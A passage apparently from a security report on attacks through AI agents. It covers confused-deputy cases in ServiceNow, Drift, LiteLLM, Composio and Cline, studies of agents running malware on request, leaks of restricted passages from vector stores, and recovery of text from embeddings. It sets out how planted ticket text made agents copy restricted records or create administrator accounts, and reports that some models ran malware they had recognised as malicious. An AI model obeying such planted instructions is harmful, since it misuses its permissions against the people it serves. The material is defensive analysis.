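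The AI agents made the vulnerability serious because a message could start one of them, and an agent that ServiceNow supplied by default could create records in any table of the customer's database. In a demonstration, Costello had this agent create a new account with administrator rights. He then reset the account's password and logged in. The agent was a confused deputy. Single sign-on gave no protection because the attacker never went through it.

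Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025. A week later ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosts and gave patches to customers who run their own, according to The Hacker News (2026), which found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. ServiceNow also removed the agent used in the demonstration. The public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on January 12. If each customer had had a different secret, an attacker would have needed to steal one from every target, but the e-mail matching would still have been dangerous wherever a secret leaked.

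### The Salesloft Drift campaign

Drift is Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records, and in August 2025 an attacker stole the OAuth tokens that Drift stored for those connections. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that a single token taken from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of any organization linked to Drift.

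From August 8 to at least August 18, the attacker used the tokens to export data from one Salesforce customer after another. The exports covered accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, which are the same kind of record as the example company's old ticket. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. The attacker searched the exported records for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores large company databases.

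Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, whereas Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Google's count includes organizations that the attacker may have reached, not only confirmed thefts. Google's incident investigators had not seen anyone use the credentials found in the records, but CyberScoop reported this within days of the campaign, too early to rule out such use.

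Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, and the exports stopped. Revoking the tokens did not invalidate any AWS keys or passwords that the attacker had already copied from support cases. Each affected company had to search its records for secrets and replace them one at a time.

Salesloft first said that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. On August 28, Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on August 9 to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They now advised customers to treat every token that Drift stored as compromised.

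### From one leaked key to a malicious release

It is not publicly known where the keys from the Drift campaign led. In an October 2026 attack on LiteLLM, however, the company traced each step from one credential to the next. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes the sequence.

1. On May 27, a LiteLLM developer published a configuration file that contained the master key to a platform the company uses to run agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for revocation. Nobody revoked it.

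2. On October 10, more than four months later, an attacker used the key to enter the platform. There they found a GitHub token that let agents propose changes to code. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and had no restrictions, so it gave control of every repository.

3. The same day, the attacker used the repositories' own automated jobs to collect the GitHub tokens of two engineers.

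4. On October 21, the attacker pointed the release system at a lookalike repository. One engineer's token started the release and the other's approved it.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, for less than two hours. It stole credentials from machines that installed it, and a machine running the gateway may hold keys to several model providers.

Any of several ordinary precautions would have broken this chain. LiteLLM could have revoked the master key in May, or given the agents a token that could only propose changes. Its usual release process also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to publish fixes faster. Under that rule, two stolen tokens should not have been enough to publish a release.

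### The Composio incident

Composio supplies connectors that let developers link their agents to Gmail, GitHub or Slack without building each connection themselves, and it stores the tokens for those connections. It held thousands of GitHub tokens belonging to its customers' users, whereas LiteLLM's platform held one powerful GitHub token. Composio disclosed an intrusion on May 21, 2026. Its bulletin (Composio, 2026), last updated on May 27 while the investigation was still open, describes how the attacker progressed.

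1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits until one gave access to an internal agentic tool, which monitored Composio's infrastructure and reported connector failures.

2. Through this tool the attacker gained greater access to the automated systems that repaired faulty connectors.

3. With that access the attacker registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox, an isolated environment in which Composio ran its tools, and was eventually able to run any code there.

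Each of these systems had a reasonable purpose, and automatic repair presumably saved Composio's engineers much work. But a tool for reporting failures had become a way into systems that could change how the connectors worked. The bulletin does not explain how the attacker got from the sandbox to the stored tokens.

Composio listed about 5,040 leaked connections, of which 5,001 were to GitHub and 12 to Gmail. Many of the rest belonged to its own test accounts. These were about 0.3% of active connections, which implies a total of around 1.7 million. One of the leaked GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code. The company then obfuscated that code to prevent the attacker from using what they had learned about it to find new exploits. It took its dashboard offline for part of this work.

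The attacker also had Gmail tokens belonging to some Composio employees. Several of the company's auxiliary systems used magic links, which are one-time login links e-mailed to the user in place of a password. As with password resets, anyone with a token for the mailbox can then log in. Composio advised its customers to turn off magic links for auxiliary systems.

Some of what later accounts treat as fact was less certain in the bulletin.

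| Claim | Status in Composio's bulletin |
|---|---|
| The attacker ran code in the tool sandbox | Confirmed |
| The attacker obtained 5,001 GitHub connections | Confirmed |
| The attacker used employees' Gmail tokens to sign in through magic links | Confirmed, but with no clear place in the sequence |
| The attacker copied 5,241 API keys from a cache | Not confirmed; the attacker "likely" had access to the cache |
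| AI systems assisted the attacker | Likely, in Composio's judgement |
| The attacker read customers' messages or project data | No finding while the investigation continued |

The 5,241 API keys were credentials for Composio itself. Customers could previously set Composio's interface to return the access tokens for their connected accounts, so a thief with a Composio key might have collected those tokens too. Composio has since hidden these tokens from everyone.

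Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, says the attack began with a stolen Gmail token and treats the loss of all 5,241 keys as certain. The "10,242 doors" in the article's title are those keys plus the GitHub tokens. Composio confirmed neither the Gmail token's role nor the loss of all the keys, and attributed the initial access to repeated exploitation attempts. Kapoor works for Material Security, which sells a tool for controlling OAuth grants. The article also cites the company's own research that 45% of security teams don't actively manage such grants, but gives no sample size.

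### Revoking credentials held by a supplier

Composio revoked all its users' GitHub tokens as a precaution, and over the next few days did the same for about 100 types of connector. It could not revoke every credential. For some Google connections that a customer's administrator had approved for a whole organization, Google's system rejected Composio's revocation requests and the tokens remained valid, so the administrator had to remove the application in Google's own settings. Composio said the connections it could not revoke were under 5% of the total, which could mean tens of thousands if the total was near 1.7 million.

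API keys were harder to revoke than OAuth tokens. When a user creates a key at some service and pastes it into a connector, the connector's maker often cannot revoke it. Composio could revoke keys for only a few services, such as Vercel and Cloudflare. It asked more than 50 other providers, including OpenAI and Notion, to find and revoke exposed keys themselves, and told its customers to ask their users to do the same.

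Those users might never have heard of Composio. Someone who connected a mailbox to Hyperagent, an agent service that used Composio's connectors, dealt only with Hyperagent. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) warned that disconnecting an account on its website deleted the stored credential but did not revoke access at the provider. Neither Hyperagent nor Composio could do anything about keys that users had typed in. Two days after it first heard about leaked GitHub tokens, and after finding further odd activity in its own Composio account, Hyperagent disabled every connection that ran through Composio.

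Composio could cancel its own API keys. It told customers to replace them by the night of May 23, then deleted every key created before late on May 22, which broke any product still using one. The company also limited existing keys to the IP addresses each customer had recently used, which blocked some legitimate customers whose addresses had changed.

The documentation company Mintlify had fewer credentials to replace. It used Composio for its Slack agent and its workflow product, and replaced the credentials for both. It had never passed its GitHub and GitLab connections through Composio, so an intruder there could not take those tokens.

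## Planted instructions that use an agent's permissions

When planted text misdirects an agent, the agent uses its own credentials on the attacker's behalf. This is an example of the confused deputy problem, which is much older than language models.

### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

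Hardy concluded that the compiler carried authority from two sources, its own permission and the customer's, and had no way to specify which one the operating system should apply. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have had to supply one for the billing file, rather than just type its name, and had none.

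A language model is prone to the same failure, and an attacker gains more control than Tymshare's customer had. The customer could change only where the compiler wrote its output. A model receives instructions and data in one stream, so a sentence in a support ticket can change which tool the model uses, what it does and what it acts on.

Suppose the example company's staff assistant reads a ticket containing planted instructions and then requests every payment on file from the customer database. The database confirms that the assistant's token is valid and that the assistant is allowed to read payments. Nothing in the request shows that a stranger's instructions prompted it. The request also travels over the connection the assistant uses every day, so there is no new connection for a firewall to block.

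### Where planted text can take an attacker

Brodt and colleagues classify lateral movement by the boundary that the injected instructions cross.

| Boundary | How the attack crosses it | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Between agents in one application | One agent's output enters a shared context and sets off another agent | Prompt Infection (October 2024): planted text spread from agent to agent |
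| Between applications on a device | The assistant uses its rights on the device to start other programs | Invitation Is All You Need (August 2025): calendar invitations made Google Assistant spy on users through Zoom |
| Between users | One person's assistant puts the instructions in messages that other people's assistants read | Morris II (March 2024): the text spread between e-mail assistants |
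| Between applications, through stored data | One application saves text that another later reads | AgentFlayer (August 2025): a Jira ticket made the coding assistant Cursor leak credentials |

The paper counts lateral movement in three of the twelve attacks it lists from 2024 (25%) and eight of the twenty-one from 2025 and January 2026 (38%). In such a small collection of prominent cases, the rise may only reflect what researchers chose to try. The categories are also harder to apply than they appear in the table. The paper labels four of the eleven lateral movement cases simply as abuse of permissions, without naming a boundary. It also gives three different totals for attacks with four or more stages (15, 21 and 22), though its lateral movement counts match its list of cases.

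The attacker doesn't have to know in advance which systems an agent can use. In an August 2024 demonstration, the injected text made the model search its own context for useful assets and choose its next step based on what it found. A stranger who files a ticket with the example company could discover the four connected systems the same way.

### Orca's server labels

Orca Security, a cloud security vendor, calls the method "AI-induced lateral movement" and describes it as a third dimension, after the network and identity. In its scenario, an attacker uses an ordinary break-in to take control of a minor program in a company's cloud. The program has no access to anything valuable, but it can edit the labels on the company's servers. The attacker writes an instruction into a label and waits for the security team's AI assistant to read it.

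Orca tried this on its own installation of Prowler, an open-source cloud scanner with an assistant that answers questions about the results. Instructions in a server's label made the assistant talk like a pirate, then list its tools and run one, which returned a list of providers. For Open Mercato, open-source business software, Orca proposed hiding the instruction in the comment on a customer's order, and again tested it with an instruction to talk like a pirate.

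These tests show that text in an obscure field can make an assistant run a tool. They don't demonstrate the credential theft and remote code execution that Orca lists as consequences, which would require an assistant with more dangerous tools. Orca also points out that the attack can succeed without any tool, because a label can get the assistant to recommend a malicious link, which an engineer who trusts the assistant may click.

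### One ServiceNow agent recruits another

In research for AppOmni, Aaron Costello found a more serious problem in ServiceNow, separate from the shared-secret flaw he also found (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow's agents can find one another and hand over work when three conditions hold, as they do by default: the underlying model supports discovery, agents published to the same chat channel join the same team, and each published agent is discoverable. According to AppOmni, administrators often don't realise that their agents are on a team.

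The attack went as follows.

1. Costello created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. This user opened a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the text of a restricted ticket into this one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.

2. An administrator asked an agent that sorts tickets to deal with the new one. That agent could read tickets but had no tool for changing them.

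3. ServiceNow's software found a second agent that could update records, and the second agent made the copy.

4. The user opened their own ticket and read the restricted text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was enabled throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send records out by e-mail.

The second agent had more powerful tools than the first, but not necessarily higher rights. By default, ServiceNow's agents run with the rights of whoever started the conversation, in this case an administrator. This stops employees from using an agent to read what they couldn't open themselves. It doesn't protect against an attacker who plants text that an agent then acts on with someone else's rights, and the attacker gains more when that person is more senior.

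ServiceNow told Costello that the behavior was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello agreed that it "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under the default settings. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors these agents, does not report any attacks on real customers. The method works only if the tools can run without human approval.

### Do agents trust other agents too much?

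Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models obey other agents more readily than people or documents. They gave agents access to a computer's command line and tried to make them install malware that would connect back to the attacker's machine. A connection counted as a success. They compared three routes:

- Direct: the malicious text was in the agent's prompt.
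- Document: the researchers hid the text, white on white, in a file that the agent retrieved while answering an innocent question.
- Second agent: the agent that read the file had no command line, but could ask another agent that did.

The first version of the study covered 17 models, and the later version covers 18. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) still quotes figures from the first version.

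| Route | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 41.2% of models | 94.4% (17 of 18) |
| Document | 52.9% | 83.3% (15 of 18) |
| Second agent | 82.4% | 100% (18 of 18) |

In the later version, the researchers tried six malicious prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any attempt worked. A model could resist 17 of 18 attempts and still count as vulnerable, which may explain much of the increase. The system prompts contained only a brief request to work securely, because the researchers wanted to know how safe the models were without added defences.

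In the direct test, five models ran the malware after recognising it as malicious. In the document and second-agent tests, every compromised system also answered the user's question correctly, so the user had no reason to suspect anything.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safety rules to requests from other agents. The best evidence is that Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models refused the command when it came from a document but ran it in the two-agent system. The other fifteen models ran it even when it came from a document. The second agent still made the attack more reliable, since the best single prompt compromised 14 models through a document and all 18 through a second agent.

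However, the comparison changed more than who was asking. The second agent received the command without the urgent and rather suspicious wording that surrounded it in the document, and its only job was to carry out what it received. To isolate the effect of trust between agents, the researchers would also have had to send the same bare command from a human, and they report no such test.

In a further experiment, the researchers limited three of the models to ping, a tool that checks whether another computer responds. A single agent could still be misled into adding the attacker's command to the address it passed to the tool. Dividing the work between two agents stopped the attack, because the second agent picked out the address and dropped the rest. When the tool was a file-search program that can also run commands, the attack succeeded on all three models, even with two agents.

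To settle such questions, *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, suggests removing the connection between the agents and seeing whether the failure remains. If it remains largely unchanged, the system inherited the weakness from a single agent. By that test, most of the compromises in Lupinacci's study look inherited, or at most amplified. Costello's attack, however, depended on the connection. The ticket-sorting agent couldn't change a record, so without the second agent the restricted text would have stayed where it was.

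Trust between agents also seems to depend on how developers set up the connection. In *The Envelope Layer* (2026), Claude resisted attacks from other agents much better once the experimenters labelled the channel that carried those agents' messages. Memories of earlier successful attacks weakened the effect. Developers can't remove all trust, because agents need some to work together. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) cites research in which more trust made agents better at their tasks, but also more likely to expose data and exceed their authority.

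### Newer models and better attacks

The models in Lupinacci's study date from November 2024 to July 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that included some newer models. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts to misdirect 13 models with planted text and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

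The competition's much lower rates are the share of attempts that worked, whereas Lupinacci and colleagues counted models that failed at least once. By their measure, all 13 models in the competition were vulnerable. Attackers can also keep trying, since they can fill in a public ticket form for free. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of working, about 140 attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

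The automated attacker in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) did better than the competitors. Its indirect attacks succeeded in 9.5% of tasks against Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.3% against Gemini 3 Pro. Claude usually ignored the planted text and finished the user's task. On legal tasks, it resisted most of the openly harmful instructions but did much worse when the attacker presented the instruction as an ordinary step in the work. *LITMUS* (2026) found that instructions delivered indirectly, for example through a skill, worked better than direct requests on both DeepSeek-v3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The later version of Lupinacci's study found the reverse.

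*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes 50 prompts that falsely claimed authority, each tried ten times on 15 models. Twelve models never complied, while GPT-4.1-mini complied 24% of the time. The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because the test's format also made some models ignore deletions that the user had authorised. The attackers also didn't adapt their prompts to each model's refusals, as a determined intruder would.

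Software around the model can add a second check, such as asking the user to approve an action. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports 104 verified flaws in 11 agent programs that could let an attacker misuse the agent's authority through text in a skill. Almost half allowed command injection, and most of the others let the attacker read or change files. Eight of the programs had approval settings that covered 89 of the flaws, but 31 of those flaws remained exploitable with the settings in use. Generating the attacks cost $2.19, excluding the cost of running the agents.

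Developers evidently don't consider the problem solved. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of a public prompt injection competition up to August 2026 and a bug bounty that several AI companies are jointly sponsoring.

### How Cline's issue-sorting agent gave access to its releases

The agent that sorted Cline's GitHub issues ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate in the competition. Yet in Adnan Khan's tests on a copy of Cline's repository, the model ran the planted command every time. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) doesn't give the number of attempts. The issue title presented the command as routine preparation for the agent's work, a kind of wording that also succeeded in the DTap tests. A low average rate therefore gives little assurance to a company whose agent can run commands.

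*Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's own account. The agent's GitHub permissions let it read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it could also run commands, and its job shared a build cache with the job that published nightly test releases. An intruder could overfill the cache to push out the legitimate files and make room for altered ones. The nightly job had access to tokens that could publish ordinary releases as well as test versions, so separating the two kinds of release gave no protection.

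Cline had several chances to stop the attack.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no substantive reply |
| January 31 to February 3 | Nightly releases fail in a way that suggests somebody has tampered with the cache |
| February 9 | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
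| February 10 | An anonymous e-mailer tells Khan that they hold working Cline credentials |
| February 17 | Somebody uses a surviving token to publish an altered version |

The token stayed valid because Cline deleted the wrong one. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed token. The altered release installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, and made no other change to the program. The same access would have let the intruder publish malware.

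Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states as fact that the intruder exploited the flaw Khan had found, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the intruder "reportedly" did. The failed releases are good evidence that someone tampered with the cache before Khan published. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the intruder used it.

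### A new class, or an old error?

Schneider makes the best case that this is a new class of lateral movement. Schneider points out that the attacker never holds the agent's credentials, and argues that no earlier technology combined access to so many systems, freedom to act without approval at each one, and control through ordinary language. Almost any text field can therefore be used to direct privileged software. Schneider also cites six security frameworks and research papers that describe the pattern. Their agreement suggests that the category is useful, but doesn't establish that the mechanism is new.

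The opposing view is that these attacks don't require a new category. In Hardy's example, Tymshare's customer never held the compiler's permission either, and each check gave the correct result for what it tested. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) argues that agents will multiply such deputies and that capabilities are still the remedy. In Cline's own explanation, which supports this view, Rizwan writes that giving a model command-line access while it reads untrusted text is functionally the same as giving that access to every GitHub user, which is already a recognizable mistake. Khan, Rizwan and Snyk agree that the individual techniques were already known and that only the combination was unusual.

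The authorization error is old, but Hardy's remedy, capabilities, only partly carries over to agents. Capabilities would have worked for the compiler because its programmers could specify which one to use for the statistics and which for the customer's output. An agent's model makes that choice while it runs, after reading text that may include the attacker's. If the staff assistant holds separate capabilities for the mailbox and the customer database, a planted ticket can still lead it to read from one and send through the other. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, gave the first formal definition of a program free of confused deputy attacks. It related that definition to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations. Such influence is hard to prevent in an agent,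 and limiting the agent's permissions only reduces what the influence can achieve.

The Cline case supports the idea of a new class less strongly than Schneider suggests, because defenders already knew to look for poisoned caches and stolen tokens. Costello's ServiceNow attack fits the description much better, because nobody stole a credential at any stage.

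## Vector stores that mix readers with different rights

An assistant can disclose the wrong document without any planted instructions, because the search returned it. In the example company, both assistants search the same store, so a website visitor who asks about late refunds may get a passage from a memo to the finance director if that passage is the closest match.

### How documents lose their permissions

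A shared drive attaches permissions to files and folders, and checks them whenever someone opens a file. An indexing program copies the text into a vector store, where the drive's checks no longer apply. The program signs in with a service account that can read everything, because an index with gaps would be of little use. It then splits each document into passages, often called chunks, and stores each one with its embedding as a new record. The record doesn't show who could open the original unless the program also copies the permissions.

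A vector search ranks records by similarity alone. Arceo and Narsing tested the consequences with three fictional tenants (finance, engineering and legal departments), each with 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. In 300 queries, a user from one department asked about another's documents. Without a permission check, 98–100% of these queries returned at least one passage that the user had no right to see. Ordinary questions would probably leak less often, since these queries were designed to find other tenants' documents. With a check, no query returned such a passage. The check also blocked all 90 attempts to get at the documents through prompt injection, because the model never received the passages.

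The check relies on a label that the indexing program attaches to every passage when it reads the document. Arceo and Narsing assume that the labels are correct, that nobody can alter them and that the store applies them faithfully. If the program mislabels a passage, the store will give that passage to the wrong tenant even though every check works as designed. The check also has to run on a server that the user doesn't control, since a user could modify an application on their own computer to skip it.

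### Separate databases, separate indexes or labels

A company can keep readers apart in several ways. In the table below, a namespace is a named part of a database that the software searches separately.

| Arrangement | Isolation | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database for each tenant | Strongest, if each has its own credentials | Rises with the number of tenants, however little they use it | A program that holds every tenant's credentials queries the wrong database |
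| An index or namespace for each group | A search can't cross the boundary, but one administrator's credential may open every group | Documents with several groups of readers need several copies | The application selects the wrong namespace |
| One index with permission labels | Depends on the right filter in every search | Least storage, but some searches are slow or incomplete | A missing filter, or a wrong or outdated label |

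*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers namespaces strong enough for the most sensitive documents, and labels adequate if the company protects them from tampering. In its running example, an officer may open only the claims in her own queue. The system filters by label, checks the results again after the search, and keeps a restricted class of documents in a separate namespace.

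Separate indexes add little storage when customers are unrelated, because they have few documents in common. They add much more inside one organization, where many documents have several groups of readers. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) measured the difference using a million Wikipedia entries and invented permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. A role is a set of rights that goes with a job, such as payroll clerk. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times the storage of a single shared index. One index for every combination of roles that some user held took up to 408 times the storage of the shared index, and searches were less than twice as fast as with one index per role.

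HoneyBee is a compromise that groups roles with similar rights and duplicates some documents. With permissions arranged like a company hierarchy, it answered queries up to six times faster than one filtered index and used 1.4 times the storage. With random permissions, it was only 1.3 times faster and used 1.9 times the storage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) divides the documents more finely, by the exact set of roles that may read each one, and reports searches about 8 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee's. However, a single filtered index was more efficient for users who may read a large part of the data.

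These designs are meant to save time and don't guarantee isolation. Both may put passages with different readers in the same index to save storage, and a search there still needs an access filter.

### Why a filter can leave nothing to read

Suppose a search returns the k closest passages and the application then removes those the user may not read. If the user may read a share p of all the passages, and permission is unrelated to relevance, each result has a probability p of remaining, so an average of k × p results remain. With k = 10 and p = 0.02, the average is 0.2 passages. The chance that the filter removes all ten is 0.98¹⁰, so about 82% of questions would get no passages, even if the store contained a good answer the user may read.

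If a user may read a fraction p of the store, a search must fetch k/p passages to find k readable ones on average. For ten readable passages and a user who may read 2% of the store, that is 500. Han and colleagues use the same factor, 1/p, to estimate how much further a search must look when an index contains passages the user can't read. But databases limit how many candidates a search may consider. Zhong and colleagues give 1,000 as a typical maximum in systems such as pgvector, which adds vector search to PostgreSQL. For a user who may read 0.5% of the store, 1,000 candidates contain five readable passages on average, so a request for ten will usually fall short.

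Arceo and Narsing measured this as a loss of recall, the share of correct results that a search finds. Their search fetched five times as many passages as it needed, then filtered them. Recall was 1.000 in a store of 100 passages, 0.100 at 1,000 and 0.002 at 50,000. It fell in exact inverse proportion to the size of the store, as the formula predicts when one tenant's document count stays fixed while other tenants add more.

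In practice, permission and relevance are rarely independent. People mostly ask about their own work, so they are allowed to see more of their results than the formula predicts, while someone who asks about another department's work may get nothing. Zhong and colleagues leave this correlation out of their model for simplicity.

When this happens, no forbidden passage reaches the user, so testing only for leaks will not reveal the problem. But users will notice it, and an administrator under pressure to restore their answers may be tempted to loosen the filter.

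### Filtering before or during the search

Software can avoid the shortage by first selecting the passages the user may read, then comparing the question with every one of them. The result is exact, but the method is too slow for large groups of passages. For small groups, Han and colleagues found it faster than the usual kind of index.

The usual index, HNSW, is a network that links each passage to similar ones. A search starts at some passage and follows links to passages closer to the question. If it visits only passages the user may read, it can reach a dead end before it finds the best ones. If it visits any passage but returns only readable ones, it can spend most of its time on text it will discard. ACORN, a modified version of HNSW, gives each passage more links so that the readable ones stay connected. Zhong and colleagues made ACORN about three times faster by combining it with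 HoneyBee, which took 1.2 times the storage.

Filtering during the search needn't reduce recall or add much delay. In Arceo and Narsing's tests, stores that could filter this way kept perfect recall as they grew. The filter added 5.5 milliseconds to a search, or 1.9%. Authentication brought the total added delay to about 19 milliseconds, whereas a commercial model took several seconds to answer.

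A company also has to decide which program applies the filter. If the application filters after the search, it has already received the forbidden passages, and one programming mistake can pass them to the model. With row-level security, the database applies the rule to each record whichever program sends the query, so a programmer can't forget to apply it. That is a better argument for row-level security than the test cited in *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG protection. In that test, row-level security reduced leaks between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, but 0.2% is only two queries in 1,000, which is too few to prove much.

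Row-level security may filter passages only after the similarity search. PostgreSQL did this in Zhong and colleagues' experiments with pgvector, which kept forbidden passages away from the application but slowed searches for users with few rights. Arceo and Narsing, however, recommend pgvector as one of the stores that can filter during a search. A company therefore has to test its own configuration, using accounts with access to very little.

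### When permissions change

A label is a copy of a permission, so it can go out of date. Suppose the example company moves a contract to a restricted folder. The drive enforces the change at once, but the store may hold a hundred passages from the contract, and anyone with the old rights can still find each passage until the indexing program updates its label.

When an employee changes jobs, a company whose labels list individual readers has to relabel every passage that employee could read. If the labels list roles instead, the company only has to remove the employee from the old role, provided the store looks up the employee's roles at each search. Zhong and colleagues note that roles tend to stay the same while the people who hold them change often, which favours labels that list roles.

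Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, blame much of the delay on the common practice of keeping embeddings and permissions in separate databases and using software to copy changes between them. They put both in PostgreSQL, which removed the delay between the two and made searches limited to one tenant 74% faster in a test with 50,000 documents. But if the original contract is on a shared drive, the company still has to copy changes from the drive to PostgreSQL.

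Separate indexes have a similar problem, because the company may have to remove passages from an index to revoke a role's access. Han and colleagues warn that removing many passages from one large network can break its links and force a complete rebuild. Some stores only mark a record as deleted and leave its embedding in place. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that the text behind such embeddings can still be reconstructed.

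A final check against the source, like the one that kept Project C from Bob in AWS's example, can catch passages that outdated labels wrongly let through, but it can't recover passages those labels wrongly excluded.

### Reading text back from embeddings

Some companies keep embeddings with fewer precautions than documents, on the assumption that nobody can turn the numbers back into words. Morris, Kuleshov and Shmatikov (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this is often possible. Their method, Vec2Text, produces a first guess at the text and embeds the guess with the same embedding model. It then uses the difference between the two embeddings to correct the guess, and repeats the process. In the best setting, it recovered 92% of texts of 32 tokens exactly. (A token in this sense is a word or part of a word, so 32 tokens is about two dozen words.)

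An attacker trains Vec2Text on a large collection of texts paired with their embeddings, which anyone who can query the embedding model can produce. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained it for newer commercial models on about 8.8 million web passages. Training it for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. They then tried to recover texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each type.

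| Type of text | Recovered exactly, OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Recovered exactly, Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short pieces of program code | 9.8% | 7.0% |

These rates are far below 92%, but the two studies used different texts and settings, so the gap doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one guess at each round, so a more thorough search might recover more. Many of the inexact reconstructions were close in meaning to the original. The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not patient records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to guess.

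Later attacks need less preparation. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents an attack that doesn't require training a new model for each type of embedding, though it recovers the main content more than the exact words. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked samples, while earlier attacks needed 100,000 to several million. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which needs query access to the victim's embedding model but no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings.

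*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that works from stolen embeddings alone, even if the attacker doesn't know which model produced them. Different embedding models place texts in similar patterns relative to one another, so vec2vec can translate the stolen embeddings into those of a model the attacker has. The attacker can then apply an existing inversion method. For some pairs of models, the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80% of e-mails and 67% of tweets.

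These percentages are the share of reconstructions that another language model, GPT-4o, judged to reveal something about the original, so 80% doesn't mean that vec2vec recovered 80% of the text. The e-mail sample had only 50 messages. Some reconstructions revealed names, dates or financial details, but the wording was usually garbled. The attack needs a fairly large store. In one test with 10,000 embeddings, only 1% of the translations were closest to the right text, compared with 81% for 50,000 embeddings and 92% for a million.

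Many passages in RAG systems are probably long enough to make their exact wording hard to recover from an embedding. Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on texts of 64 tokens, whereas each document in Arceo and Narsing's tests had about 512. *Rep2Text* (2025) studied a related problem, recovering text from a language model's internal representation of it. A measure of word overlap fell from 0.46 for texts of 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128, but a topic score was still 0.68 at 256. A single embedding of a long passage may likewise reveal its topic but not every sentence.

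In most companies, the vector store keeps the passages next to their embeddings, so a thief who copies it can read the text directly. Inversion, which reconstructs text from embeddings, matters when a company stores the text elsewhere, for example because it sends only embeddings to an outside search provider. If the texts are short, such as chat messages or ticket titles, and the thief can query the embedding model, the company should assume that the thief can read many of them. With long passages, the thief is more likely to learn subjects and some names, which may be harmful enough if the subject is an unannounced merger. Morris and colleagues advise guarding embeddings like the original text, which is sensible in both cases, especially since newer attacks need less access.

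Inversion also limits the protection a company can expect from access rules built into embeddings. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that, for example, rotate the embeddings differently for each access policy, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. Rotation preserves the distances between embeddings, so searches within one policy still work, but it also preserves the kind of pattern that vec2vec uses. Such a scheme may therefore stop readers from searching documents under other policies without hiding the text from someone who steals the embeddings, although Jha and colleagues did not test this.

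### McKinsey's Lilli

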